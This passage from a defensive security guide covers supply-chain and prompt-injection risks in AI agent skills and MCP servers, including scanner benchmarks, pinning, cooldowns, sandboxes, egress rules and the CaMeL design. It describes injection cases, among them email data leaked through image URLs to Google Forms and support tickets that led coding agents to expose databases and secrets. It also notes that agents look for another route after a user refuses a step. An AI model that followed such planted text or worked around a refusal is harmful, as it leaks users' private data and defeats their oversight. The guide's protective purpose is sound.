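The package may also fetch other code later. In January 2026, researchers at SafeDep demonstrated this with a skill whose script needed another package but didn't specify a version. At the time of review, that package was harmless or did not exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious version afterwards, and the next run would install it without any change to the skill's files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no review could have caught this, because the malicious code did not exist yet.

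Reviewers also disagree about what counts as malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a review of 359 skills that a detector had flagged. Reviewers judged 131 malicious and 27 harmless, and classified 80 as security-testing tools that are offensive by design. The other 121, about a third, were still in dispute after independent review. A developer in a hurry to use a tool is unlikely to judge it more reliably. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which many people struggled to identify malicious MCP servers.

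### Pinning and changed descriptions

Pinning means telling the package manager to install one exact version. Adding a hash, or checksum, makes it reject a file whose contents differ from those recorded. A lockfile does the same for the other packages the tool needs, which would block the attack SafeDep demonstrated.

Pinning ensures that a tool's code stays the same, but the pinned code may itself be unsafe. Pinning postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15, which was harmless, would have protected a user from version 1.0.16, which sent the author a copy of every email. A user who had pinned 1.0.16 would have kept sending those copies.

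Pinning also doesn't control text that arrives while the program runs. A remote MCP server sends its tool descriptions when the application requests them, and its operator can rewrite them at any time. Pinning a local program that connects to the server doesn't prevent this, because the descriptions are not part of that program. Even a local server can change its descriptions without an update, as the second server in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration did after its first launch.

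An MCP client can detect such changes in a few steps:

1. When the user approves a server, the client saves each tool's name, description and parameter definitions, and calculates a hash of them.
2. Each time it receives a new tool list, it calculates the hashes again and compares them with the saved ones.
3. If a hash differs, or a new tool appears, the client keeps that tool away from the model.
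4. It shows the user the old and new text side by side and asks again.

The comparison has to happen before the new description enters the context. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), clients have no built-in way to detect these changes, and *MCP-38* (2026) says that current clients do not alert users to them.

Checking a hash has the same limitation as pinning a package, because a description that was malicious from the start will still match. *MCP-38* also describes servers whose operators add a backdoor to the code without changing the tools' interface. Comparing descriptions can't detect this, and users of a remote server can't inspect its code.

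### Waiting before updating

Many malicious releases are online only briefly. A cooldown makes the package manager ignore any version published within the last few days, which gives people time to find and remove a bad one. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff, who examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week.

Several package managers, including npm and uv, offer cooldowns, as does Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that 135 had adopted the setting by the end of April 2026, most of them with a seven-day cooldown. It also found a project that had used the wrong name for the setting, so its cooldown did not delay any updates.

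GitHub has since made a three-day cooldown the default. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases this on a review of 21 incidents, in most of which a cooldown could have kept the malicious version away from users. If editors applied the same delay to extensions, it would also have outlasted the 11 hours during which Cursor's marketplace served the tampered Claude Code extension. Three days would not have been enough for postmark-mcp, whose malicious version may have stayed on npm for eight days, and no practical delay would have helped against function-color, which went unnoticed for about two years.

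*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install the release and discover the problem. This criticism is fair where victims make the discovery, but weaker where security companies scan new packages automatically, as Koi did when it found postmark-mcp.

Delaying updates can also leave known flaws open for longer. Datadog notes that cooldowns don't protect against accidental flaws, because these can remain in old releases for years. The usual solution is to exempt security fixes from the delay, but that works only if the publisher labels them as such. Ollama did not label the release that fixed Bleeding Llama as a security fix, so an exemption might have missed it.

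### How well scanners recognise malicious skills

A scanner automatically examines a tool and warns about anything suspicious. Its quality depends on the share of malicious tools it detects and the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The table gives results for six of the twelve configurations they tested.

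| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanners that use a language model catch more malicious skills because they can compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose. They also raise more false alarms, since harmless skills often install software or request access tokens too.

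The researchers generated most of the malicious skills themselves and checked in a sandbox that each one worked. VirusTotal's detection rate rose to 87.9% on 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most of them delivered conventional malware, which VirusTotal is good at recognising. VirusTotal would be a poor choice against a new attack written in plain English.

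What a warning means also depends on how rare malicious skills are. If a scanner detects a share *d* of malicious skills and flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and a share *m* of all skills is malicious, then the share of its warnings that are correct is *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*)). The February 2026 study of two skill registries confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000. Applied to 100,000 skills with that many malicious ones, the benchmark's rates give very different results for two scanners:

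- Sentry's scanner would flag about 23,500 skills, of which about 154 would be malicious, and would miss about 3. A warning would be right once in about 150 cases, but a clean result would be fairly reassuring.
- VirusTotal would flag about 134 skills, of which about 34 would be malicious, and would miss about 123. A warning would be worth taking seriously, but a clean result would tell the user almost nothing.

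These figures apply only if skills in a registry resemble those in the benchmark. Attackers can make the real results worse by running a public scanner on their own skill and revising the skill until the warnings stop.

### Scanning with a local model

Someone who wants to keep unpublished skills private might prefer a scanner that uses a local model. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's scanner with and without one on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Without a language model, the scanner detected 73 malicious skills and flagged 33 harmless ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model running in Ollama, it did worse on both measures, detecting 68 malicious skills and flagging 40 harmless ones.

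The researchers' own system also detected 68 malicious skills but flagged only 5 harmless ones. It ran each skill in a sandbox and examined both its files and its behaviour. The system needs far more than a laptop, because it used a 122-billion-parameter model for its main judgements and Claude Opus 4.8, a cloud model, to operate the sandbox.

Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, detected 91% of the malicious skills here but 35.6% in *MalSkillBench*. The two tests used different samples, and Truong-Le and colleagues counted even a single alert as a detection, so the rate may differ again for the skills a developer downloads.

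The choice of model also affects other scanners' results. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports detection rates from 35% to 95% for the same system with three different models as the judge.

### When scanners disagree

Marketplaces often show results from several scanners side by side, but the scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh, and only 33 skills were flagged by all five. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that 81.9% of flagged skills on ClawHub had a warning from just one of three scanners.

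Some of the disagreement comes from scanners looking for different things. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-message skill that passed an access token to a script in a command. Snyk's scanner treated this as serious enough to block the skill. Three other scanners passed the skill, and only one of them reported any problem, a missing warning to users. When the researchers mapped four scanners' reports on 386 skills to common categories, about 80% of the risks still appeared in only one scanner's reports. A warning from one scanner is therefore worth checking even if every other scanner passes the skill.

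Different scanners can all miss the same kind of attack. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners on 36 skills with malicious instructions in their images rather than their text. The best scanner flagged 11.1%, and most of the warnings concerned content that was already in the clean versions of the skills.

### Scanners for MCP servers

An MCP scanner may check the tool descriptions a server sends, the code behind them, or both. Zhao and colleagues tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers they had built. The first, mcp-scan, detected 4, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard detected more, including every server in some categories of attack, but none in others. Each of its scans took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

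The test also showed that mcp-scan has to launch a server to read its descriptions, so any hostile start-up code runs before the scan finishes. A developer who scans an unfamiliar server this way on her own laptop may let that code steal her data.

Most other evaluations concern accidental flaws in non-malicious servers. An attacker who can influence a tool call, for example through a planted instruction, may be able to exploit such flaws. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five analysers on 100 published servers and tried to reproduce every reported flaw on an isolated machine.

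| Analyser | Flaws reported | Flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own | 150 | 124 (83%) |
| A language model reading the code | 126 | 64 (51%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 (37%) |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 (19%) |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 |

The percentages show how often each analyser's reports were right. Nobody knows what share of all flaws each one found. Cisco's scanner checked only whether each tool's code matched its description. That is a reasonable test for deception, but it can miss dangerously careless code that is described honestly. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) argues that scanners that assess only descriptions have the same limitation, because many real flaws lie in how the code handles the values it receives, which a description doesn't reveal.

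### Flaws in published servers

Zha and colleagues also ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025. SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 possible flaws, mostly excessive access to files and other resources or unsafe handling of commands. Multiplying that total by 83% would not give a reliable number of real flaws. Servers with 50 or more tools accounted for nearly a third of the reports that involved several tools, but for none of the reports of that kind in the confirmed sample.

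About 31% of the reports concerned combinations of tools that might look safe one at a time, so a reviewer who reads each tool separately could easily miss the problem. One server for controlling a web browser had tools to open pages, click on things and upload files. Together, these tools could upload a private file from the user's disk to an attacker's site. The server's developer at first considered this outside the project's security scope, but changed how uploads handled file locations about two weeks later.

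There are far fewer confirmed public records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws and found that 24 actually concerned MCP. Most of the 24 were critical or high in severity, and they affected clients and software libraries as well as servers. The low number is not reassuring, because a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has looked for it and reported it.

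Surveys of remote servers go out of date especially fast. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested 414 servers on the public internet, reports a turnover of 41.6% in three days. Its results don't apply to servers on people's own machines, which may be the majority.

### The prompt before a server starts

The Model Context Protocol documentation requires an application to show the complete launch command, with all its arguments, before one-click setup of a local MCP server. A shortened command might show a familiar program name but hide a later instruction that sends a private file to a website. The documentation also recommends highlighting risky parts of the command, such as a request for administrator rights or access to the folder that holds login keys.

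Even a complete command doesn't show what is in the package it starts. The requirement also applies only to one-click setup, so a user who copies settings from a web page into a configuration file may never see a prompt.

### How approval prompts fail

Approval prompts don't cover what a server's own code does, and they can obscure important details of the calls they do cover. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the stolen messages were in the dialog but out of view. Commands are a more common problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found 31 in which the prompt had not told the user enough. Some commands were too complicated to interpret. Others were short and looked routine, such as one that runs a project's setup script, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human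 Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in current products show just such a command on a single line.

Even an accurate approval prompt shows only one step. Reading a private file and posting a comment may each be fine, but together they can publish the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes prompts that connect the current request with earlier steps and state their combined consequence.

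Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. A user who blocks one tool from reading a file may soon be asked to approve a shell command that reads the same file. Attackers can also avoid the prompt altogether. In about half of PromptArmor's 20 vulnerabilities, the approval step was weak or the attack bypassed it.

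### How often people simply approve

Users who face many prompts tend to stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before a study of MCP permissions. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is small and people may misremember what they do, but most probably overstate how careful they are.

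In 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files, users had let the agent act without asking. They accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show what share of users work this way or how often a prompt prevented damage.

Neither study measures how often people approve harmful requests that they could have recognised as harmful, which would be the best test of approval as a defence. Such a test would also have to separate carelessness from pressure, because *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get work done rather than growing trust. Software that stops asking after many quick approvals may therefore be relying on approvals that the user gave without checking the requests.

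The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) warns that approval fatigue also weakens protection against lookalike tools, since showing where a tool comes from doesn't help someone who approves it without reading its name.

### When asking the user works

Approval works best for actions that are rare, have serious consequences and are easy to understand from the approval prompt. Suppose the developer's agent tries to post a pull request on her public GitHub project. If the prompt shows the full text, including her salary, with a notice that it will be public, she needs no security training to refuse. She is much less likely to notice a problem in the morning's fortieth request to read a file.

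Removing routine approval prompts therefore helps make the remaining ones effective. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic reported that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, though the benefit depends on setting up the sandbox correctly.

Narrow permissions can also reduce the number of approval prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that lets users set rules, such as allowing emails only to colleagues' addresses. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts. A rule like that would have stopped the redirected email in Invariant Labs' shadowing demonstration, even if nobody noticed the wrong address.

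The case for asking a person to approve actions has grown stronger as agents take more actions that affect the outside world. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 published MCP tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Sending, publishing, paying and deleting are often hard to undo, and a person may know something about the recipient or the purpose that no fixed rule covers.

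### Before installing an unfamiliar tool

A developer can work through these checks in order and stop as soon as one gives her a good reason not to continue.

1. Decide whether the tool is necessary and what it would be able to reach. A feature already in the agent may do the job without adding another author's code.
2. Find the tool through the website of the service it connects to, not through a search or a marketplace ranking. Check that the publisher's name matches and that someone still maintains it.
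3. Download the package without running it. Read its install scripts, the full launch command and the list of other packages it needs.
4. Scan the files with a scanner that doesn't launch the tool. Investigate any warning, but don't treat a clean result as approval.
5. Choose a version that has been public for at least a week, unless a newer one fixes a known flaw. Record its hash and pin the packages it depends on.
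6. Start it for the first time in a sandbox, with test data and without real passwords or tokens. Read the tool descriptions it sends and save a copy.
7. Give it the narrowest token that works. Keep approval prompts on for anything that sends, publishes, pays or deletes, and repeat the relevant checks when the code or the descriptions change.

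## Sandboxes, network limits and separating data

Even someone who checks every tool and reads every approval prompt will eventually miss something. It is therefore safer to assume that an attacker has already deceived the model or written one of the tools, and to limit what the model and its tools can access.

### Ways to isolate a program

The simplest method is to run the agent under its own operating system account. The agent then can't open the developer's home folder, provided the folder's permissions exclude other accounts. It can still use the network and read any file that is open to everyone on the machine.

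A process sandbox applies stricter rules to one program and everything it starts. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic says the operating system enforces the limits while a command runs, so they apply whichever command the model issues.

A container gives a program its own set of files but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over everything inside it still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation, but a lot of work to set up.

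Exceptions can undo any of these protections. A virtual machine doesn't protect a home folder that the user shares with it. Anthropic warns against giving a sandboxed program access to the socket that controls Docker, which runs containers, because this effectively gives the program access to the whole host.

A sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then use the network. For example, it could change a script that another program later runs outside the sandbox.

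### What the sandbox has to surround

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands that the model requests. Local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages also run outside it, but follow separate permission rules. If the developer uses the sandbox settings to block a folder of keys, shell commands can't read it, but the file-reading tool and any local MCP server still can.

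Stronger isolation can have the same gap. Docker's sandbox product runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine, but Docker states that local MCP servers using the stdio transport run on the host and that the agent reaches them through a gateway. So although the virtual machine would contain commands from a prompt-injected model, a hostile server like those in the MIOU campaign could still search the host for passwords and wallets.

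One solution is to start the agent itself inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine, so that the servers it launches are inside too. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program, can do this and can also wrap a single MCP server. Wrapping each server separately gives better protection, since a server that shares the agent's sandbox can read the project and anything else in it. The NSA also recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features.

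The runtime is still a test version. It blocks network access and most file writes until the user configures it. Anthropic advises users to block changes to Claude Code's settings files, because a sandboxed session could otherwise add an MCP server that runs without limits at the next launch.

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on MCP systems by the component that should stop them first. It found that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the host application, the network connection and the software supply chain. A shell sandbox has a similar weakness, because it restricts the commands the model issues but not the installed MCP servers.

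### Default settings in five products

| Product | Default limits on the agent | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | No sandbox until the user turns it on | Outside the sandbox |
| Codex, May 2026 | Commands can write only in the project and temporary folders and can't use the network | Outside the sandbox if the user has marked them as trusted |
| Zed, August 2026 | Terminal and fetch tools can't write outside the project or use the network | Not among the tools the sandbox covers |
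| OpenCode, June 2026 | No sandbox | No sandbox |
| Docker's sandboxes, August 2026 | The whole agent runs in a virtual machine | On the host, if they use stdio |

When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the project and a few other folders, but they can still read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords. If a missing component keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. The model can also request permission to rerun a blocked command outside it. Users can turn off both fallbacks in the settings.

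OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes stricter defaults for Codex, but if a user turns on network access for commands, that access is unrestricted unless the user also turns on the proxy that enforces domain rules. Codex's web search works separately and by default uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. This reduces exposure to text recently planted on a live page, though OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results.

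Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets the agent request wider access and shows the user the reason. The agent may never request access to the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its own files, because scripts there can run outside the sandbox. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, relies on approval prompts. *Does opencode support sandboxing?* quotes the project's security policy, which says that the prompts help users stay aware of what the agent is doing and are not meant to isolate it. The policy recommends a container or virtual machine for isolation.

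Sandbox defaults change often, so a test on the user's own machine is more reliable than a table of defaults. Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run a few harmless commands that the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in the home folder. The agent has to run them because commands that the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

### Controlling where programs can connect

Egress control works best when a program has only one route to the network. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has no network connection of its own and must connect through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested site against an allow-list, which starts empty, and the user can approve sites as commands need them. Programs that can't use a proxy, including most database software, can't connect even to permitted sites.

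The proxy also refuses a connection if a permitted hostname resolves only to the user's own machine, which helps protect local services such as an Ollama server without a password. On macOS, however, a setting that lets commands reach one local service lets them reach every local service. A developer who turns it on to test a website also lets those commands use Ollama.

By default this proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it allows or blocks a connection based on the domain name the program gives. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise its destination, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but it can also read everything the programs send, so the user has to protect it carefully.

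The filtering proxy that the NSA recommends can stop a hostile MCP server only if the server's traffic passes through it. A firewall around a virtual machine covers every program inside it, so users don't have to configure each one.

Strict network rules are easier to apply with a local model, because the agent doesn't need to connect to a provider and can work without internet access. An agent in a virtual machine still needs a connection to a model server on the host. The NemoClaw exposure is a reason to make that connection through one password-protected port instead of opening the model server to the whole network.

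### How a permitted domain received stolen email

An allow-list fails if an attacker can receive data at one of the permitted addresses. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes in detail how the email application Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms.

The attacker only had to send the user an email, which the user didn't have to open. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the application's AI read the instructions planted in that email along with the other messages and produced an image whose address submitted a form. In a single response, PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical information. In another test, one response leaked parts of more than 40 emails. These were demonstrations, and PromptArmor does not report any theft by criminals.

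Blocking uploads to Google's domain while allowing downloads would not have stopped the leak, because the form accepted data in the address of an ordinary image request, which looked like a download. Removing the domain from the list would have closed this route, but not another that PromptArmor found, in which the AI's web search could open any address.

PromptArmor reported the main flaw on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released its first fix the next day. More fixes followed until 11 January 2026, the day before PromptArmor published its findings. In April 2026 PromptArmor reported that Codex could also leak a user's emails to a Google form, and OpenAI has since fixed this.

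The allowlists used by Salesforce and Antigravity also included unsuitable domains, which undermined them. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison says it is tricky to find domains that nobody could use to receive stolen data.

Large services host many people's accounts under the same domain name, so a rule that allows GitHub allows the attacker's repository as well as the developer's. A more precise rule would permit only the developer's repository, or make the proxy reject any access token except hers. Rejecting other tokens would also have stopped the Claude Cowork leak, which depended on the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. The developer can also download documentation and packages in advance, so that the agent doesn't need the outside site while it works.

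### Credentials that can do less

An attacker who controls an agent can use any password or token the agent can use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there. The credential should therefore allow as little as possible.

The Coalition for Secure AI cites a demonstration involving Supabase, a database service, in which researchers planted instructions in a support ticket. Coding tools such as Cursor then exposed private tables through an MCP server with direct access to the database. A database account that could read only the support tickets would have prevented this, even though the model followed the instructions.

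The Model Context Protocol recommends that servers start with minimal permissions, mostly for reading, and request more when an operation needs them. This also makes it easier to respond to a theft, because a developer can revoke a token that covers a single task with little disruption. If every tool uses the same token, revoking it interrupts all of her work, so she may put it off.

A credential that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old log or backup, but it doesn't stop a thief who uses it immediately. Willison recommends giving coding agents credentials for accounts that have strict spending limits and don't run live services.

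The agent may not need to hold the credential. Docker keeps keys on the host, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests, so the keys never enter the virtual machine. Claude Code can similarly give sandboxed commands a placeholder and replace it with the real token on requests to approved sites. Both methods stop an attacker from copying the credential, but a deceived model can still misuse it while the session runs, so the credential also needs narrow permissions.

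During set-up, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can use the network and any secrets the project needs. It then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. A developer can do the same on her own machine by installing the packages before she starts the agent.

### Keeping private data away from untrusted text

Permissions can also depend on what the agent has read. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the lethal trifecta and says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities:

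- processing untrustworthy input
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

An agent that needs all three abilities should act only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's third ability is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule also covers some damage that doesn't involve theft.

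Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it needs confirmation before booking anything and can't open web addresses it made up. A research assistant reads pages and fills in forms, so it runs in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems may read only material from known authors.

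The coding agent's restriction is probably the hardest to apply, because text from outsiders can appear in places that look internal. Willison describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a customer's email to a support desk automatically became a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, the agent could follow instructions in it and send out a secret from the code. An MCP server by an unknown author also counts as untrustworthy input, even if it handles only the user's own files, because its author writes the tool descriptions.

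Separate sessions are a useful boundary because each starts with an empty context. The developer can research a problem on the web in one session and work on private code in another. But if she copies notes from the first session into the second, she may also copy planted instructions. The second session then has both untrusted text and private data, so it must not be able to send anything out. Meta also allows an agent to start with web access and gain access to internal systems later in the same session, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate outside.

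Meta gives no measurements of how well the rule works or how many tasks it rules out. It also warns that the rule doesn't replace ordinary limits on permissions. The rule doesn't stop hostile code either.

### Tracking where data came from

A design called CaMeL allows private data and untrusted text in the same task but controls how they can affect each other. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the developer asks an agent to find a client's email address in the minutes of a meeting and send the client a report:

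1. One model sees her request but not the minutes. It writes a short program that opens the minutes, extracts the address and sends the report.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs to interpret the minutes, a second model reads them and returns the address. This model has no tools.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may receive it. Before sending the report, it checks these labels against a set of rules.

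Instructions hidden in the minutes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw them. They might still make the second model return the attacker's address. The rules have to guard against this, for example by requiring the developer to confirm any recipient whose address came from a document that outsiders could edit. This approach is called information-flow control, because the software controls where each piece of data may go.

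CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. The guarantees cover only the actions that its rules govern, so a planted sentence could still produce a misleading summary.

CaMeL could limit a coding agent more, because it works best when the agent can plan its steps before reading anything. Developers often ask for work that can't be planned that way, such as following a project's set-up instructions or fixing whatever error appears next. Someone also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the user gets the same stream of confirmation prompts that people tend to approve without reading.

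The design doesn't require a cloud model, but the published results come from cloud models, so they don't show how many tasks a small local model would complete. The first model has to write a correct program without seeing the data, which is harder for a weak model. Because the checks are ordinary software, a weak model should mostly reduce the number of tasks completed rather than the level of security.

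### One developer's set-up

Suppose the developer runs a local model in Ollama and keeps a private code repository on GitHub. Her agent needs web access and two MCP servers by authors she doesn't know. One searches the documentation of programming libraries online, and the other queries a database of client records on her laptop. In a single session under her own account, a planted sentence on a web page could lead the agent to send client records to a stranger, and either server could copy her files. She can reduce both risks as follows:

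1. She replaces the client records with invented ones wherever the task allows. Data that isn't there needs no protection.
2. She creates two virtual machines and shares no part of her home folder with either.
3. The research machine contains the agent and the documentation server. It can reach the web, but it has no code, client data or access tokens.
4. The coding machine contains the agent, a copy of the repository, the database server and a copy of the database. She installs the packages it needs and then cuts off its internet access.
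5. Ollama stays on the host and listens only on the loopback address. Both machines reach it through a proxy with a password. The proxy passes on requests for answers but not requests to create, upload or replace models.
6. She copies notes from the research machine to the coding machine as plain text and treats them as untrusted.
7. When the code is ready, she exports the changes as text, reads them and applies them to a clean copy. She sends this copy to GitHub herself, with a token that works only for that repository.

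The proxy in step 5 matters because both sessions share one model server. Without the proxy, a hostile program on the research machine might use a flaw like Bleeding Llama to read the coding session's prompts from the server's memory. The program could also change the model's template to plant instructions in the coding session.

A hostile documentation server can record her searches and return misleading text, but there are no private files for it to read. A hostile database server can read every record but can't send any out. It could hide some in the code, which would leak them if she published it, and this is one reason to read the changes in step 7. A deceived model on the research machine can leak whatever she typed there. On the coding machine it can write insecure code, so she still has to test the result.

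This arrangement is slower because the agent can't look up an unfamiliar error while it works on the code, and she has to copy text back and forth. If she rarely needs the client records, she could use one virtual machine with invented data and keep web access on. The code would then be the only private data at risk.

### Controls against the published cases

The table applies five controls to cases from the earlier sections. "Prevents" means the control, set up correctly, would have stopped the theft or demonstration as it was carried out. "Limits" means the attacker would have gained less. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts, because nobody has replayed the cases with each control in place.

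| Case | Sandbox around the shell | Sandbox around the agent and its MCP servers | Egress rules for every program | Narrow credentials | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue that exposed private projects | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Prevents | Prevents |
| WhatsApp rug pull | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Prevents |
| Superhuman | Untouched | Untouched | Prevents only if the list excludes the Google domain | Untouched | Prevents, but rules out the summary |
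| postmark-mcp | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| MIOU | Untouched | Limits | Prevents, unless the malware comes from a permitted site | Untouched | Untouched |
| MemTensor plugin | Untouched | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Untouched |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | Untouched | Limits if the editor is inside | Limits | Limits | Untouched |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
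| NemoClaw | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Bleeding Llama | Untouched | Untouched | Prevents the upload if the rules cover the model server | Limits | Untouched |

A sandbox around the shell does little in most of these cases, because the data left through an MCP server, an extension or the application itself. It helps when an attack gets the model to run commands, as in the Downloads case. The malicious package in that case would still have installed if the sandbox rules allowed npm, but its code would have had access to fewer files and connections.

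Egress rules stop hostile code from contacting unfamiliar addresses, but they would not have stopped the theft in the GitHub and WhatsApp cases, where the data left through a service the user needed. Separate sessions would have kept the planted text away from the private data in both cases.

None of the five would have stopped postmark-mcp, which stole only the emails it was installed to send. NemoClaw is a difficult case for separate sessions because a changed template puts the attacker's text into every session that uses the model. This would remove the protection from a session that is safe only because it reads trusted text, but a session that can't send anything out would still be protected.

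### After a suspected theft

The developer's first step is to disconnect the affected machine from the network, including Wi-Fi. If the agent ran in a virtual machine, she can disconnect and pause that machine. Deleting it immediately would stop the attack but also destroy evidence of what the attacker took.

Next she should replace her credentials from a different, clean device, since malware on the affected machine could capture the new ones. It makes sense to start with accounts that can unlock others, such as her email and password manager, and then move on to GitHub, cloud services and any tokens for publishing packages. She also has to end all active sessions and revoke existing tokens and SSH keys, because a stolen session token can remain valid after a password change.

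Records kept by outside services can show whether anyone used the stolen credentials. Signs of misuse include unfamiliar logins, new keys, changed permissions, unexpected package releases and messages the account's owner didn't send. Records on the affected machine are less reliable, since hostile code may have altered them.

The NSA advises organisations to log every tool call in advance, with its exact parameters and the identities involved. Such a log could reveal a WhatsApp message containing stolen text, but not files that a hostile server copied by itself. To detect that copying, the developer needs a record of network connections. Tool-call logs can also contain passwords and private text, as Cursor's stolen session records did, so they need protection.

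If hostile code ran under her own account, she should reinstall the operating system, because removing the package may leave other malware behind. If it ran only in a virtual machine, she can usually replace only that machine, unless it shared folders or credentials with the host. If the attacker only deceived the model, she may not need to reinstall anything, but she has to check every command the agent ran and every file it changed. She should take particular care with files that take effect later, including shell start-up scripts, MCP settings, instruction files, the agent's stored memories and the model's template.

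She should restore the project from a version that predates the attack and review later changes before adding them back. She should use the new credentials only on the rebuilt machine. Replacing credentials doesn't undo the loss of client records, and the law may require her to tell the clients what the attacker took.
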